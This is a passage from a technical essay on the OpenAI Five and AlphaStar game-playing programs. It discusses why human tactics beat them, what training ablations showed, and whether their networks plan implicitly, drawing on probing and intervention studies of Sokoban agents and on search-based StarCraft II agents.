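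Leaving training on would probably not have helped much. At its largest, OpenAI Five's training adjusted the weights using batches of about three million time steps, and a 45-minute game contains 20,000. A lost game would have been less than 1 per cent of a batch, and the program needed many batches to change its play noticeably. In 2017 OpenAI corrected the one-on-one bot's weakness within days, but only because its engineers understood the problem and changed the training games. Fixed weights explain why a successful tactic kept working, but not why it worked the first time. They were not a particular factor in MaNa's win, where all the drops took place within a single game.

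Gaps in training are the most direct explanation for why a tactic worked the first time. The magic wand is the clearest case, because OpenAI knew exactly which items the bot had trained against. Gaps can also arise when training allows a situation but the program's opponents never produce it. OpenAI Five trained against copies and older versions of itself, which tended to fight in groups, so it would rarely have faced a team that refused to fight for 40 minutes and used invisibility to attack buildings. Brockman thought invisibility was something the program could still learn, which fits this explanation. He called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training". They may have made matters worse, because players use particular items to reveal invisible heroes, and a script bought the program's items.

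OpenAI Five didn't master Earthshaker, one of the 17 heroes, despite plenty of practice, so a lack of examples doesn't explain every weakness. Earthshaker has an ability called Fissure that raises a wall of rock across the ground. Berner and colleagues report that the program had trouble with the geometry of this wall, and that Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in training games. A lack of examples may also only partly explain the program's trouble with split-pushing, if its training games contained more split-pushing than the tactic's success suggests.

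The lack of look-ahead is another possible cause, and it could explain why gaps in training did so much harm. Even if it had never trained against a magic wand, a bot that simulated the fight with the game's real rules would have predicted that Pajkatt's health would go up, and could have stayed away. Simulating the next minute could also have shown that OpenAI Five's ancient would fall before its heroes got home, or that the 2017 bot's tower was about to face a wave of creeps alone. In these cases search could have made up for missing experience, because the result depended mostly on the rules and on things the program could observe.

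Split-pushing as a whole would have been harder to foresee, because OpenAI Five would have needed to predict that its opponents would keep avoiding fights. If it had searched ahead on the assumption that they would play as it did, it would have expected them to gather for a battle and might have sent its heroes to the same wrong place. MaNa's drops pose a similar difficulty, since the right number of Stalkers to leave at home depends on whether he intends to come back. A player can learn such things during a game, but search doesn't allow this unless its model of the opponent changes with what the opponent has done.

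Go programs that search have also lost to exploits. The most famous example is KataGo, which a strong amateur beat repeatedly in 2023 with a method that another program had discovered. Losses to exploits therefore do not by themselves show that a lack of look-ahead caused them. A direct test would have been to add search to OpenAI Five, leave its weights unchanged, and have the team that had beaten it ten times play it again.

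## Training experiments: what the strategic play depended on

Berner et al. and Vinyals et al. ran ablations, which remove or change one component to measure what it contributes. In every version they tested, a network chose its actions without searching ahead by simulating the game. The results can therefore show what strong play depended on in training, but not what search would have added. They also cannot separate implicit planning from learned habit, because better training could strengthen either.

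Full training runs cost too much to repeat for every question, so most of the experiments were small. OpenAI typically trained for about a week at one-eighth of the scale it used for Rerun. DeepMind trained only on Protoss against Protoss games on one map, and stopped after 10 billion steps. The full league would reach that many steps in a little over two days, while the final AlphaStar trained for 44 days.

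### How far ahead rewards counted

In its most direct experiment on long-range play, OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it with several different horizons, keeping one at 180 seconds for comparison. Copies with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent. Win rates kept rising up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

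Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could assign credit correctly over such spans. The result is good evidence that training could make use of distant rewards, since an agent that learned only from immediate ones would have gained nothing from a longer horizon. But a longer horizon also gives later rewards more weight relative to immediate ones. A win ten minutes away has 4 per cent of its full weight with a horizon of 180 seconds and 43 per cent with a horizon of 12 minutes. An agent could therefore improve simply by learning a habit of giving up some gold now for a better chance of winning.

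Very long horizons were also unnecessary. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of at most six minutes, so Berner and colleagues count the original program's increase from six to 14 minutes among the changes that were "ultimately not important".

In another small run, OpenAI removed the rewards for gold, towers and other events, leaving only a reward for the final result. It also raised the horizon to an hour. With the usual 180 seconds, a win 20 minutes away would have counted for about 0.1 per cent of its full value. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat OG. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning roughly 80 per cent of games, so the agent was far stronger than the bot but far weaker than the version that beat OG.

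This agent learned more slowly than one with the usual rewards and played the opening less well, but it coordinated its heroes in fights towards the end of the game. One would expect this pattern if credit spreads backwards from the final result, because the value function becomes accurate for late positions first. Teamwork in fights evidently did not depend on the extra rewards. It is unclear whether longer training would also have produced a strong opening.

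### What the agents met in training

Trial and error rarely discovers an action that is rewarded only after many correct steps. A policy that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a sequence of ten steps in 35 per cent of attempts, but a sequence of 100 in only 0.003 per cent. OpenAI shortened the sequence in some training games by randomising the starting conditions. If Roshan starts with almost no health, heroes can kill him in a few blows, and so learn that he is worth killing before they are able to beat him at full strength. A hero that starts with more armour or speed can win a fight that it would otherwise learn to avoid.

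This account rests mostly on the designers' observations. The random assignment of heroes to lanes was the only one of these variations that they tested by removing it. Removing it made little difference, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been necessary. The weakened Roshan may also have had less effect than it seemed.

The best degree of reward sharing changed as the agents improved. Up to a rating of about 125, agents learned fastest when each hero received only its own rewards. At 150 and 175, sharing half of the rewards worked best. The researchers expected full sharing to be best at the highest level, but the agents in their experiment did not reach that level.

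This learning required a huge supply of new games. When the system used each piece of data two or three times instead of once, learning took about twice as long. An agent that reused its data about six times seemed to level off below a rating of 75, weaker than the scripted bot. OpenAI increased the reuse by running fewer games in parallel, so a lack of variety in the data may have contributed to these results.

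The experiment on hero-pool size bears on whether the program just memorised what to do with each line-up. OpenAI trained agents on pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes, and tested all of them with the same five heroes. The agent trained on 80 heroes learned at 0.8 times the speed of the agent trained on the usual 17, so it needed about 25 per cent more training to reach the same rating. But over the same number of games, it had practised with each test hero only about a fifth as often. Much of what it learned with other heroes must have carried over to the test heroes. Memorising each line-up separately would have been hopeless, since 80 heroes allow about 85 million times as many pairings of teams as 17.

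The test covered only early training and did not measure how well the agent played the other 75 heroes. Berner and colleagues suggest that a program with the larger pool could have reached a similarly high level with about 20 per cent more training, but this is an extrapolation. Some heroes may matter little in early fights but require difficult strategic choices at a professional level.

### Rerun

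OpenAI trained Rerun in a full-scale experiment to measure how much performance it lost by using "surgery", its method of transferring a trained network to a new version of the game or to a larger design without starting again. OpenAI Five had undergone surgery more than twenty times. Rerun, which had none, reached a rating of 258 after 42 days and went on to beat OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games.

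OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun, so its strength was not the limit of what a program without search could achieve. At least part of its shortfall came from its training history. Rerun needed only a fifth of the computation, but that figure leaves out the work of finding its settings, which OpenAI did during the ten months of the original run.

Rerun's win rate against OpenAI Five also does not show whether Rerun had the same weaknesses. Like OpenAI Five, Rerun trained by self-play, and it may have had just as little practice against opponents who avoid fights. Berner and colleagues do not report testing it against the split-pushing tactic that had worked in the Arena.

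A single item, the Divine Rapier, disrupted the new run. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their rating fell, and they improved again in a repeat of the run without it. OpenAI Five had received the Rapier only after its heroes had begun to share all rewards equally, which Rerun's heroes were not yet doing. The researchers suspect that the item made individual rewards so variable that the value function became unreliable. If they are right, whether the same network succeeds at a strategic decision could depend on when that decision entered its training.

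### Human data in AlphaStar

DeepMind rated each agent in its ablations by having it play 11,000 full games against 57 test agents. The test agents included the first 20 Protoss main agents and the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from a full league, which were weaker than later ones. The other 17 followed particular human strategies. On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated zero.

| Agent | Rating |
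|---|---:|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in bot in the test | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies (*z*) added | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning added 84 rating points to imitation when the agent was free to move away from human play. Penalizing it for moving away added another 380. A likely reason is that an unrestricted agent abandons human strategies before it has learned to carry them out well, although the ratings alone do not establish this. Instructing the agent to follow particular human strategies added 140 more points. DeepMind added the components in a fixed order, so each gain depends on what was already in place, and the instructions might have helped more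 without the penalty.

The AlphaStar agent trained without human data was barely better than a bot that does nothing. OpenAI's agent, trained with only win-or-loss rewards, learned to beat a scripted bot without imitating anyone. It had an easier start because creeps march and fight by themselves in Dota 2 and a script bought its items, while a StarCraft agent has to learn to build an economy before it can fight. The two experiments also differed in length and scale, but together they suggest that learning strategy from scratch depends heavily on how much of the game runs without the agent having to learn it.

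Some failures that look strategic may be failures of execution. DeepMind first trained its network designs by imitation alone and tested them against the elite bot. A basic network won no games. Letting the network choose the delay between its actions raised the win rate to 7 per cent, and a better way of selecting units raised it to 36. Adding the transformer raised it to 71 per cent, and adding connections between units and map positions raised it to 87. All of these networks were trained on human play, so the weaker ones had examples of sensible strategies but could not reproduce them well enough to win.

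None of the reported ablations removed the LSTM from either program. Doing so would have measured how much of the play depended on memory of earlier events.

### Feedback, hidden information and speed

To test its learning methods separately from the league, DeepMind trained agents against a fixed mixture of ten early league exploiters. An agent whose value function could use the opponent's observations won 82 per cent of its games, compared with 22 per cent for an agent without that information. Only the value function received the information, so the whole difference came from better feedback in training. An agent can therefore learn to act much better under the fog of war without any procedure for simulating what the fog hides.

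The other learning methods mattered less. With V-trace alone, the agent won 49 per cent of games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73 per cent, and adding UPGO, which reinforces successful stretches of lost games, raised it to 82 per cent. These agents faced the same ten opponents in training and testing, so the experiment measures how well they learned to counter those opponents and gives little evidence of how they would do against new ones.

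DeepMind also varied the limit on how fast an agent could act, relative to the limit in the ladder games:

| Action limit | Rating |
|---|---:|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| None | 1,392 |

Halving the limit to about 132 actions a minute barely weakened the agent. Even at a tenth of the normal limit, or about 26 actions a minute, it was rated well above the imitation agent. This is some of the best evidence that AlphaStar's strength did not come mainly from speed. However, even a slow agent never misclicks, and it can use its few actions where they matter most.

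Agents that were allowed to act faster performed worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have refined their unit control instead of learning varied strategies. If so, limiting speed helped AlphaStar learn strategy, though the faster agents might have caught up with longer training.

### Forgetting and the choice of opponents

To measure how far an agent forgot how to beat older strategies, DeepMind found the past version against which it did worst, and averaged that lowest win rate over the course of training. The researchers compared four ways of choosing opponents:

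| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past versions, chosen with equal probability | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest to beat | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced an agent rated almost as highly as the best one, but on average it lost more than half its games against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat. This weakness barely affected its rating, which was measured against a fixed set of opponents. Berner and colleagues report no experiment that varied the share of games OpenAI Five played against its past versions.

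### Exploitability and exploiters

Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the formula Vinyals and colleagues give for converting ratings into win rates, the full gain of 284 points means winning about 67 per cent of games against the weaker agent. Their approximation to the formula gives about 76 per cent. The test may favour the full league somewhat, because 20 of the 57 test agents were themselves league exploiters.

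To measure exploitability, DeepMind compared whole leagues instead of single agents. Each league chooses the mixture of its players that is hardest to exploit, and its *relative population performance* is the expected win rate of its mixture against the other league's:

RPP = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Pᵢⱼ qⱼ.

Here Pᵢⱼ is the chance that player i of the first league beats player j of the second, and pᵢ and qⱼ are the shares of these players in the two mixtures.

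Suppose a league has one player, who beats opponent X 90 per cent of the time but opponent Y only 20 per cent. A rival league that has both X and Y always sends Y, so the first league wins only 20 per cent of its games. The first league then adds a second player, who beats X 30 per cent of the time and Y 70 per cent. If it uses the original player in 36 per cent of games and the new one in 64 per cent, it wins about 52 per cent of the time against either opponent.

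In DeepMind's experiment, the score was 6 per cent for main agents alone, 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter. The population as a whole became much harder to exploit. But in the example, the score rose without any improvement in the original player, and part of DeepMind's gain may likewise not reflect better main agents. People on the ladder faced a single main agent for each race, without the exploiters. The main agents' higher ratings are better evidence that they benefited from the exploiters.

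Exploiters also account for nearly all of the roughly three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league. In StarCraft, an early attack can beat a player who spends everything on the economy, that player can outproduce one who builds heavy defences, and heavy defences can stop the early attack. An exploiter that specialises in one of these strategies is likely to beat one of the other two and lose to the other. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but this explains only part of the difference. At the league's training speed, the main agents would have saved about 250 to 300 copies, which form at least 2.5 million groups of three. About 200 of these groups were cycles, which is fewer than one in 10,000, compared with about one in 40 among groups with at least one exploiter.

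A main agent that beats all three specialists must either recognise which one it is facing or use an opening that is safe against all of them. Liu found that AlphaStar varied its openings very little, which suggests that it used a safe opening, at least for the first minutes. After that, it still had to respond to what its scouts found. Neither solution requires look-ahead if the agent has trained against all three opponents.

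### Strategies held out of training

DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 strategies from outside the league. For each strategy, it trained a separate agent, without exploiters, and had that agent follow a chosen human build order. The strategies included early aircraft and a cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons inside the enemy's base early in the game. DeepMind counted a strategy as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games against it.

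The share of strategies that the main agents beat rose steadily over the 44 days. The published caption appears to be reversed. It describes the share of test agents that beat the main agents, but the graph's label and the main text both indicate the opposite.

This is evidence that the main agents were robust to more than the exact opponents in the league. Yet the strategies were not necessarily new to them, because they had learned from human games and played against exploiters that started from human-like play. The threshold is also lenient, since a tactic that still won 45 per cent of games would count as beaten even though a human player who found it could keep winning with it at that rate.

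Two other measurements support the same conclusion. The least exploitable mixture of players in the league consisted mostly of recent ones, so old strategies seldom became effective again. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents became harder to find. However, exploiters were limited to four billion steps, only about a day at the league's speed, so these results would not show a weakness that takes a week to discover.

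### Later leagues

Groups with less computing power found it hard to reproduce this training. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes an open-source StarCraft II program, reports that a single exploiter training period of AlphaStar's length took more than ten days, which left the league with too few different opponents. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, especially as it improved. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up within one period.

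An exploiter's win rate may fall because the main agent has fewer weaknesses, or only because the exploiter has too little time to find them. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps the league structure but proposes a way to train exploiters with less data, which could allow a more thorough search for weaknesses with the same resources.

Stronger play does not prove that a later league made its agents less exploitable. SCC, for example, beat top professionals who had little chance to study it. A proper comparison would freeze the finished programs, train new exploiters against each with the same large training budget, and measure the highest win rate any exploiter reached.

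## What the networks' internal states reveal about planning

If OpenAI Five planned implicitly, the plan should have left traces in the LSTM's state, which carried information from one decision to the next. Raiman and colleagues looked for such traces and concluded that OpenAI Five planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They found information about the future, but it is harder to establish that the program used it to plan. Later work on a puzzle game shows what better evidence would look like.

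### How the decoders worked

The researchers trained small neural networks, called decoders, to predict events from each hero's LSTM state. One predicted whether the hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Others predicted which part of the map the hero would reach, whether the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings, and the future rewards or penalties from kills and deaths.

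For events such as the fall of a building, the decoder learned to reproduce a label that grows as the event approaches:

yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ).

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by the factor γ with each step further back. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900. At 7.5 steps a second, an event 60 seconds away is 450 steps away, so its label is (1 − 1/900)^450, or about 0.61. The label is 0.78 at 30 seconds, 0.47 at 90 seconds and 0.08 at five minutes. If a hero will reach the same place twice, the "max" makes the label depend on the earlier visit.

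A decoder's output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will come. An output of 0.30 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in about two and a half minutes, or that it has an even chance of falling in one minute, since a certain fall in one minute would give 0.61 and half of that is about 0.30. For kills and deaths, the researchers used a sum instead, yₜ = γ·yₜ₊₁ + xₜ, so two deaths in the near future count for more than one.

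The training data came in stretches of 34 seconds, too short to contain an event a minute away. The decoders handled this the same way the value function did. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds. When the stretch ends, 26 seconds remain, and an accurate decoder gives 0.81. Training uses this estimate as the label for the end of the stretch and discounts it over the preceding 256 steps, which gives 0.81 × 0.75, or 0.61 again.

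According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI prevented the building decoders' errors from changing the rest of the network. Any information the decoders extracted from the LSTM's state therefore came from training the network to play.

### What the decoders found

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using states from successive versions of the network. They measured recall, the share of events that a decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best after 10,000 versions, while predictions of the enemy's objectives were still improving at the end, after 56,000. The decoders also predicted events earlier from the states of longer-trained versions.

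These versions apparently belong to Rerun, whose skill rating rose from 210 after 15,000 versions to 258 after 54,000. Its play therefore kept improving long after the predictions of its own objectives had stopped improving. Better anticipation of the enemy may have contributed, but anticipation and skill could also have improved together for other reasons.

To get the range of 30 to 90 seconds, the researchers plotted the earliest moment at which a decoder correctly predicted each event. This favours long lead times, because a prediction that appears early, vanishes and returns still counts from its first appearance. The range therefore does not show that a decoder could reliably predict every attack in the next 90 seconds.

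The researchers also ran the decoders on the two games against OG. At one point in the second game, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five's heroes would attack a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds, the heroes had approached it, and the decoders also predicted an attack on another tower, on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, a human player's hero came to defend, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

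The predictions also differed sensibly between heroes. In the first game against OG, Berner and colleagues found that when the decoders predicted an attack by only some of the heroes, the others were busy elsewhere on the map. The LSTM's state therefore contained more than a general sign that a tower was in danger. The predictions of kills and deaths behaved similarly. In one scene, the death prediction rose as enemies closed in on a hero, then fell as the hero narrowly escaped.

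Raiman and colleagues also examined the network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent actions, items and heroes. The embeddings of actions with similar functions started out no more alike than those of other actions, but became much more alike during training. This similarity may help the network apply what it learned about one item to another. It is evidence of generalisation, which a program that acts from habit would need as much as one that plans.

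### Predicting the winner

Another small network used the LSTM's state to estimate the probability of winning. At every point in the last segment of a game, its training label was 1 if the game was won and 0 if it was lost. For earlier segments, the label was the network's own estimate at the end of the segment. The labels were not discounted, so after enough games the estimate for an early position approached the share of games won from similar positions.

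In the first game against OG, the predictor's estimate of the chance of winning fell after the early loss of three heroes, then rose to 95 per cent at around 18 minutes. Berner and colleagues replayed this game through successive versions of Rerun. Version 5,000 could recognise some situations that favoured a win, and the estimates of later versions moved closer to OpenAI Five's, although the two programs had trained separately.

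The success of the win predictor, which also supplied the scores for the draft search, is good evidence that training produced a consistent judgement of who was ahead, but weak evidence of planning. Berner and colleagues point out that even spectators with little playing experience can estimate who is ahead from simple rules. A probability of winning also doesn't show what will happen next or what to do about it. Unlike the building decoders, the win predictor had a small influence on the LSTM's training, so its success is partly due to training for that purpose.

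### From decoding to planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give three conditions for planning: an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The decoder study is mainly relevant to whether OpenAI Five formed plans, and its results on that question have other possible explanations.

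An action can be predictable without being planned. Anyone who sees a doctor's hammer fall towards a patient's knee can predict the kick, which is only a reflex. If training had reinforced a habit of gathering near weak towers and another of attacking once enough heroes were there, a decoder could learn to predict the attack a minute early, as soon as the heroes began to move, even if the network did not represent the attack as a goal.

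Much of the information may also have come straight from the network's input, since five heroes walking towards a damaged tower are a good sign that it will soon fall. Training a second decoder on the raw observations and comparing the two would show what the network added, but Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies language models that play games over several rounds. It compares a simple predictor that uses only the visible history with a *probe*, a decoder (usually a very simple one) that is applied to the model's internal state. The predictor did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, but it was no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, where the probe did much better. Only the result for the opponent's type is evidence that the model had worked something out.

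Future actions may be easier to predict from a network's internal state than from its raw observations even if the network does not plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict the next five moves of several programs that play the puzzle game Sokoban. For MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned model, access to its search results raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40 to 87 per cent. Access to the internal state moderately improved predictions both for a network thought to plan implicitly and for an ordinary one that showed no sign of planning. Chung and colleagues note that a network's state may contain a plan, or may represent the present in a form that is easier to learn from.

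OpenAI Five's design is another reason to expect its internal state to contain information about the future. The policy and the value function shared the LSTM, and training adjusted it for both. To estimate future reward, the value function had to predict events that carried rewards or penalties, such as falling towers and deaths. The LSTM's state could therefore have contained signs of these events even if the policy did not use them.

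The abandoned attack against OG is consistent with both explanations. A planner might have called it off because it predicted a lost fight. A program that had learned to break off attacks when defenders arrive would have done the same, and an accurate decoder would have detected the change either way. Berner and colleagues describe a similar scene from the first game, in which two heroes attacked a tower until human players chased them away. They write, more cautiously than Raiman and colleagues, that the heroes "plan perhaps to kill it".

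These decoders learned from events that actually happened, so they gave one forecast for each event and could not reveal any option the program rejected.

No one reported changing the LSTM's state to see whether the heroes' behaviour changed with it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains why this test is useful, using a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A probe can reconstruct the board from the network's internal state, which shows that the information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers alter the internal state to match a different board and leave the list of past moves unchanged. If the network then predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, it must be using the representation.

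Researchers could test whether the decoded information influences OpenAI Five's play by shifting the LSTM's state until the decoder predicts an attack on a different tower. If the heroes then turned towards that tower, the information would be part of what directed them. If they kept to their original course, it might be a by-product. Researchers would learn much more about the program from this test than from a more accurate decoder.

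### Planning in Sokoban networks

Researchers have run tests of this kind on model-free networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Levels differ in layout, so a network can't memorise the solutions in advance.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network behind most of this work, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates each square's numbers partly from those of neighbouring squares. The most studied version has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. The design has no built-in component for simulating moves or comparing routes.

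After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels. When it was trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. It also solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers held it still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more computation but no new information. This is what we would expect from a program that plans, though a complicated set of learned responses might conceivably have the same effect.

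Bush and colleagues therefore trained probes on the network's internal state. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and which way. The simplest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and used only the network's memory for that square, so they could do little calculation themselves. They predicted far better than probes trained on the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

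When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation. The researchers also show cases where the network first represented a short, blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These cases suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers selected the cases and did not measure how often such corrections happen.

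They then changed the plan in levels they had built with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that their probes associated with "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. Making these changes in the last layer led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively. The representation therefore influenced what the agent did over many later moves.

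Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on ordinary difficult levels. They could predict the movement of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They also measured how often a change to a decoded quantity changed the agent's next action as intended:

| Decoded quantity | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
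|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, an attempt counts as successful if the researchers could steer the box or agent in any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. The next box was easier to decode than the agent's own direction, but altering it had almost no effect on behaviour. The same danger applies to OpenAI Five, since a quantity can be easy to read from a network's state even when changing it hardly affects what the network does.

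A failed intervention can also mislead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues identified the parts of the memory that represent the agent's route and altered them directly. This changed the agent's action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe, which had picked up activity that correlated with the plan but was not part of it. So if an experimenter altered OpenAI Five's state and the heroes did not respond, the method might be at fault.

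The 2025 study also explains in part how the network constructs its plans. Some parts of the memory, which the researchers call *path channels*, work like maps of the board. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The network fills in these maps as follows:

- It marks the first possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
- Learned connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
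- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, the direction with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

The connections that extend a route reflect where a box ends up after a push. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned model of how moves change the board, although training rewarded only success at the puzzle. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes remained active.

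The researchers also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the remaining channels. The network thus depended on plans it carried from one step to the next. The researchers found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained separately.

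This fits the definition of implicit planning well, although the comparison between routes is crude. The network doesn't calculate each route's length, and it tends to choose a short route only because it connects box and target sooner. This may explain why the 2024 study found no separate score for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the best.

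### From Sokoban to Dota 2

The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to plan even if its program has no search procedure and its training uses no model. The lack of both in OpenAI Five therefore does not rule out implicit planning. But the results do not show that OpenAI Five planned, because the two programs differ in ways that matter for planning.

DRC's memory is laid out like a map of the board, so the network can extend a route across it one square at a time. OpenAI Five's LSTM had no such layout. When Guez and colleagues replaced DRC's map-like memory with ordinary LSTMs, the network solved only 74 per cent of levels, and they found that a simple LSTM did not benefit from extra time. OpenAI Five's LSTM was much larger and had far more training, so it may have developed abilities that these small networks lacked. Still, the network whose memory is most similar to OpenAI Five's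 has the weakest evidence of planning.

OpenAI Five also ran its network only once for each observation, whereas DRC ran through its layers three times. This is a smaller obstacle, because Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in DRC networks without the repeated runs, and OpenAI Five could in principle have spread its computation over the 225 observations it received in 30 seconds.

The games also make different demands. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and no opponent interferes, so a good plan remains good. In Dota 2, a plan to take a tower may fail because of heroes hidden in the fog. A useful plan would have to account for what opponents might do, which the Sokoban networks never had to represent. A single bad move also does less harm in Dota 2, and every game takes place on the same map. Habits may therefore take a program further in Dota 2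 than in Sokoban, where each level is new and one push can make the level unsolvable.

Researchers who wanted to repeat the Sokoban experiments would also need to know what to look for. In Sokoban, a plan consists of moves between squares, so Bush and colleagues knew which probes to train. A plan in Dota 2 might concern a tower, an enemy hero, a share of the gold or the next ten minutes. The building decoders are a reasonable start, but failing to find one kind of plan would not rule out the others.

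Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they write that it remains unanswered whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment". Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) have since investigated whether model-free agents plan implicitly in open-ended environments, in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*.

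### AlphaStar

No published study appears to have decoded future events from AlphaStar's LSTM state or altered that state to change the agent's play. Raiman and colleagues mention AlphaStar as another program that succeeded without explicit macro-actions, but they examined only OpenAI Five, so their results are not evidence about what AlphaStar's network represented.

DeepMind had earlier used probes on an agent that played capture the flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that simple probes could read facts about the current game from the agent's recurrent state, and that single units in the network responded to whether an opponent held the agent's flag. These findings show that the agent kept track of the present state of the game, but not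 that it looked ahead.

A similar study of AlphaStar could help explain its defeat by MaNa, in which it repeatedly brought its army home to deal with the same transport. If a probe could read the number of earlier drops from the LSTM's state, the network had stored the relevant history but failed to act on it. If not, the information had already been lost. Researchers could then test whether the memory of the drops influenced AlphaStar's decisions by changing the stored history and checking whether it left some units at home.

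## Programs that search or predict in comparable games

Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI reported testing whether look-ahead improved its finished program's play. Researchers have since compared how the same trained network plays with and without search in StarCraft II and in Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the types of each other's pieces. The StarCraft II agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. Other researchers have given predictive models or written plans to language models that play StarCraft II, usually while making other changes too.

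### Tree search in StarCraft II

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, trained agents on about 1.4 million recorded human games. The agents played no games of their own during training, and a single network had to handle all three races. One agent used the design of MuZero, which searches with a learned model. Its network converts an observation into a list of numbers, h, and predicts how an action a will change that list:

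hₖ₊₁ = L(hₖ, aₖ).

The network uses each predicted list to estimate who will win and which actions are likely to come next. The agent can apply L repeatedly to follow a line of play without running the game. It learned to do this by imitating the recorded players and predicting the results of their games.

The agent draws about 20 candidate actions from its policy instead of considering all 10^26 possible actions. It explores their continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines more if they have looked good so far. The search chooses only the type of action and the delay until the next one. The imitation policy still chooses the units and the target, so the agent can use search to decide whether to build a turret but not where to put it.

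| Agent | Rating | Lowest win rate against a reference opponent | Win rate against the built-in bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuZero design, with search | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| Best-rated agent trained on rewards, no search | 1,563 | 43% | 97% |
| Imitation, refined on games won by top players | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| MuZero design, without search | 1,425 | 30% | 92% |
| Imitation only | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
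| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

The built-in bot is the strongest that does not cheat, and its rating is fixed at 1,000. Mathieu and colleagues' formula for the lowest win rate subtracts that rate from 1, but their figures make sense only without the subtraction.

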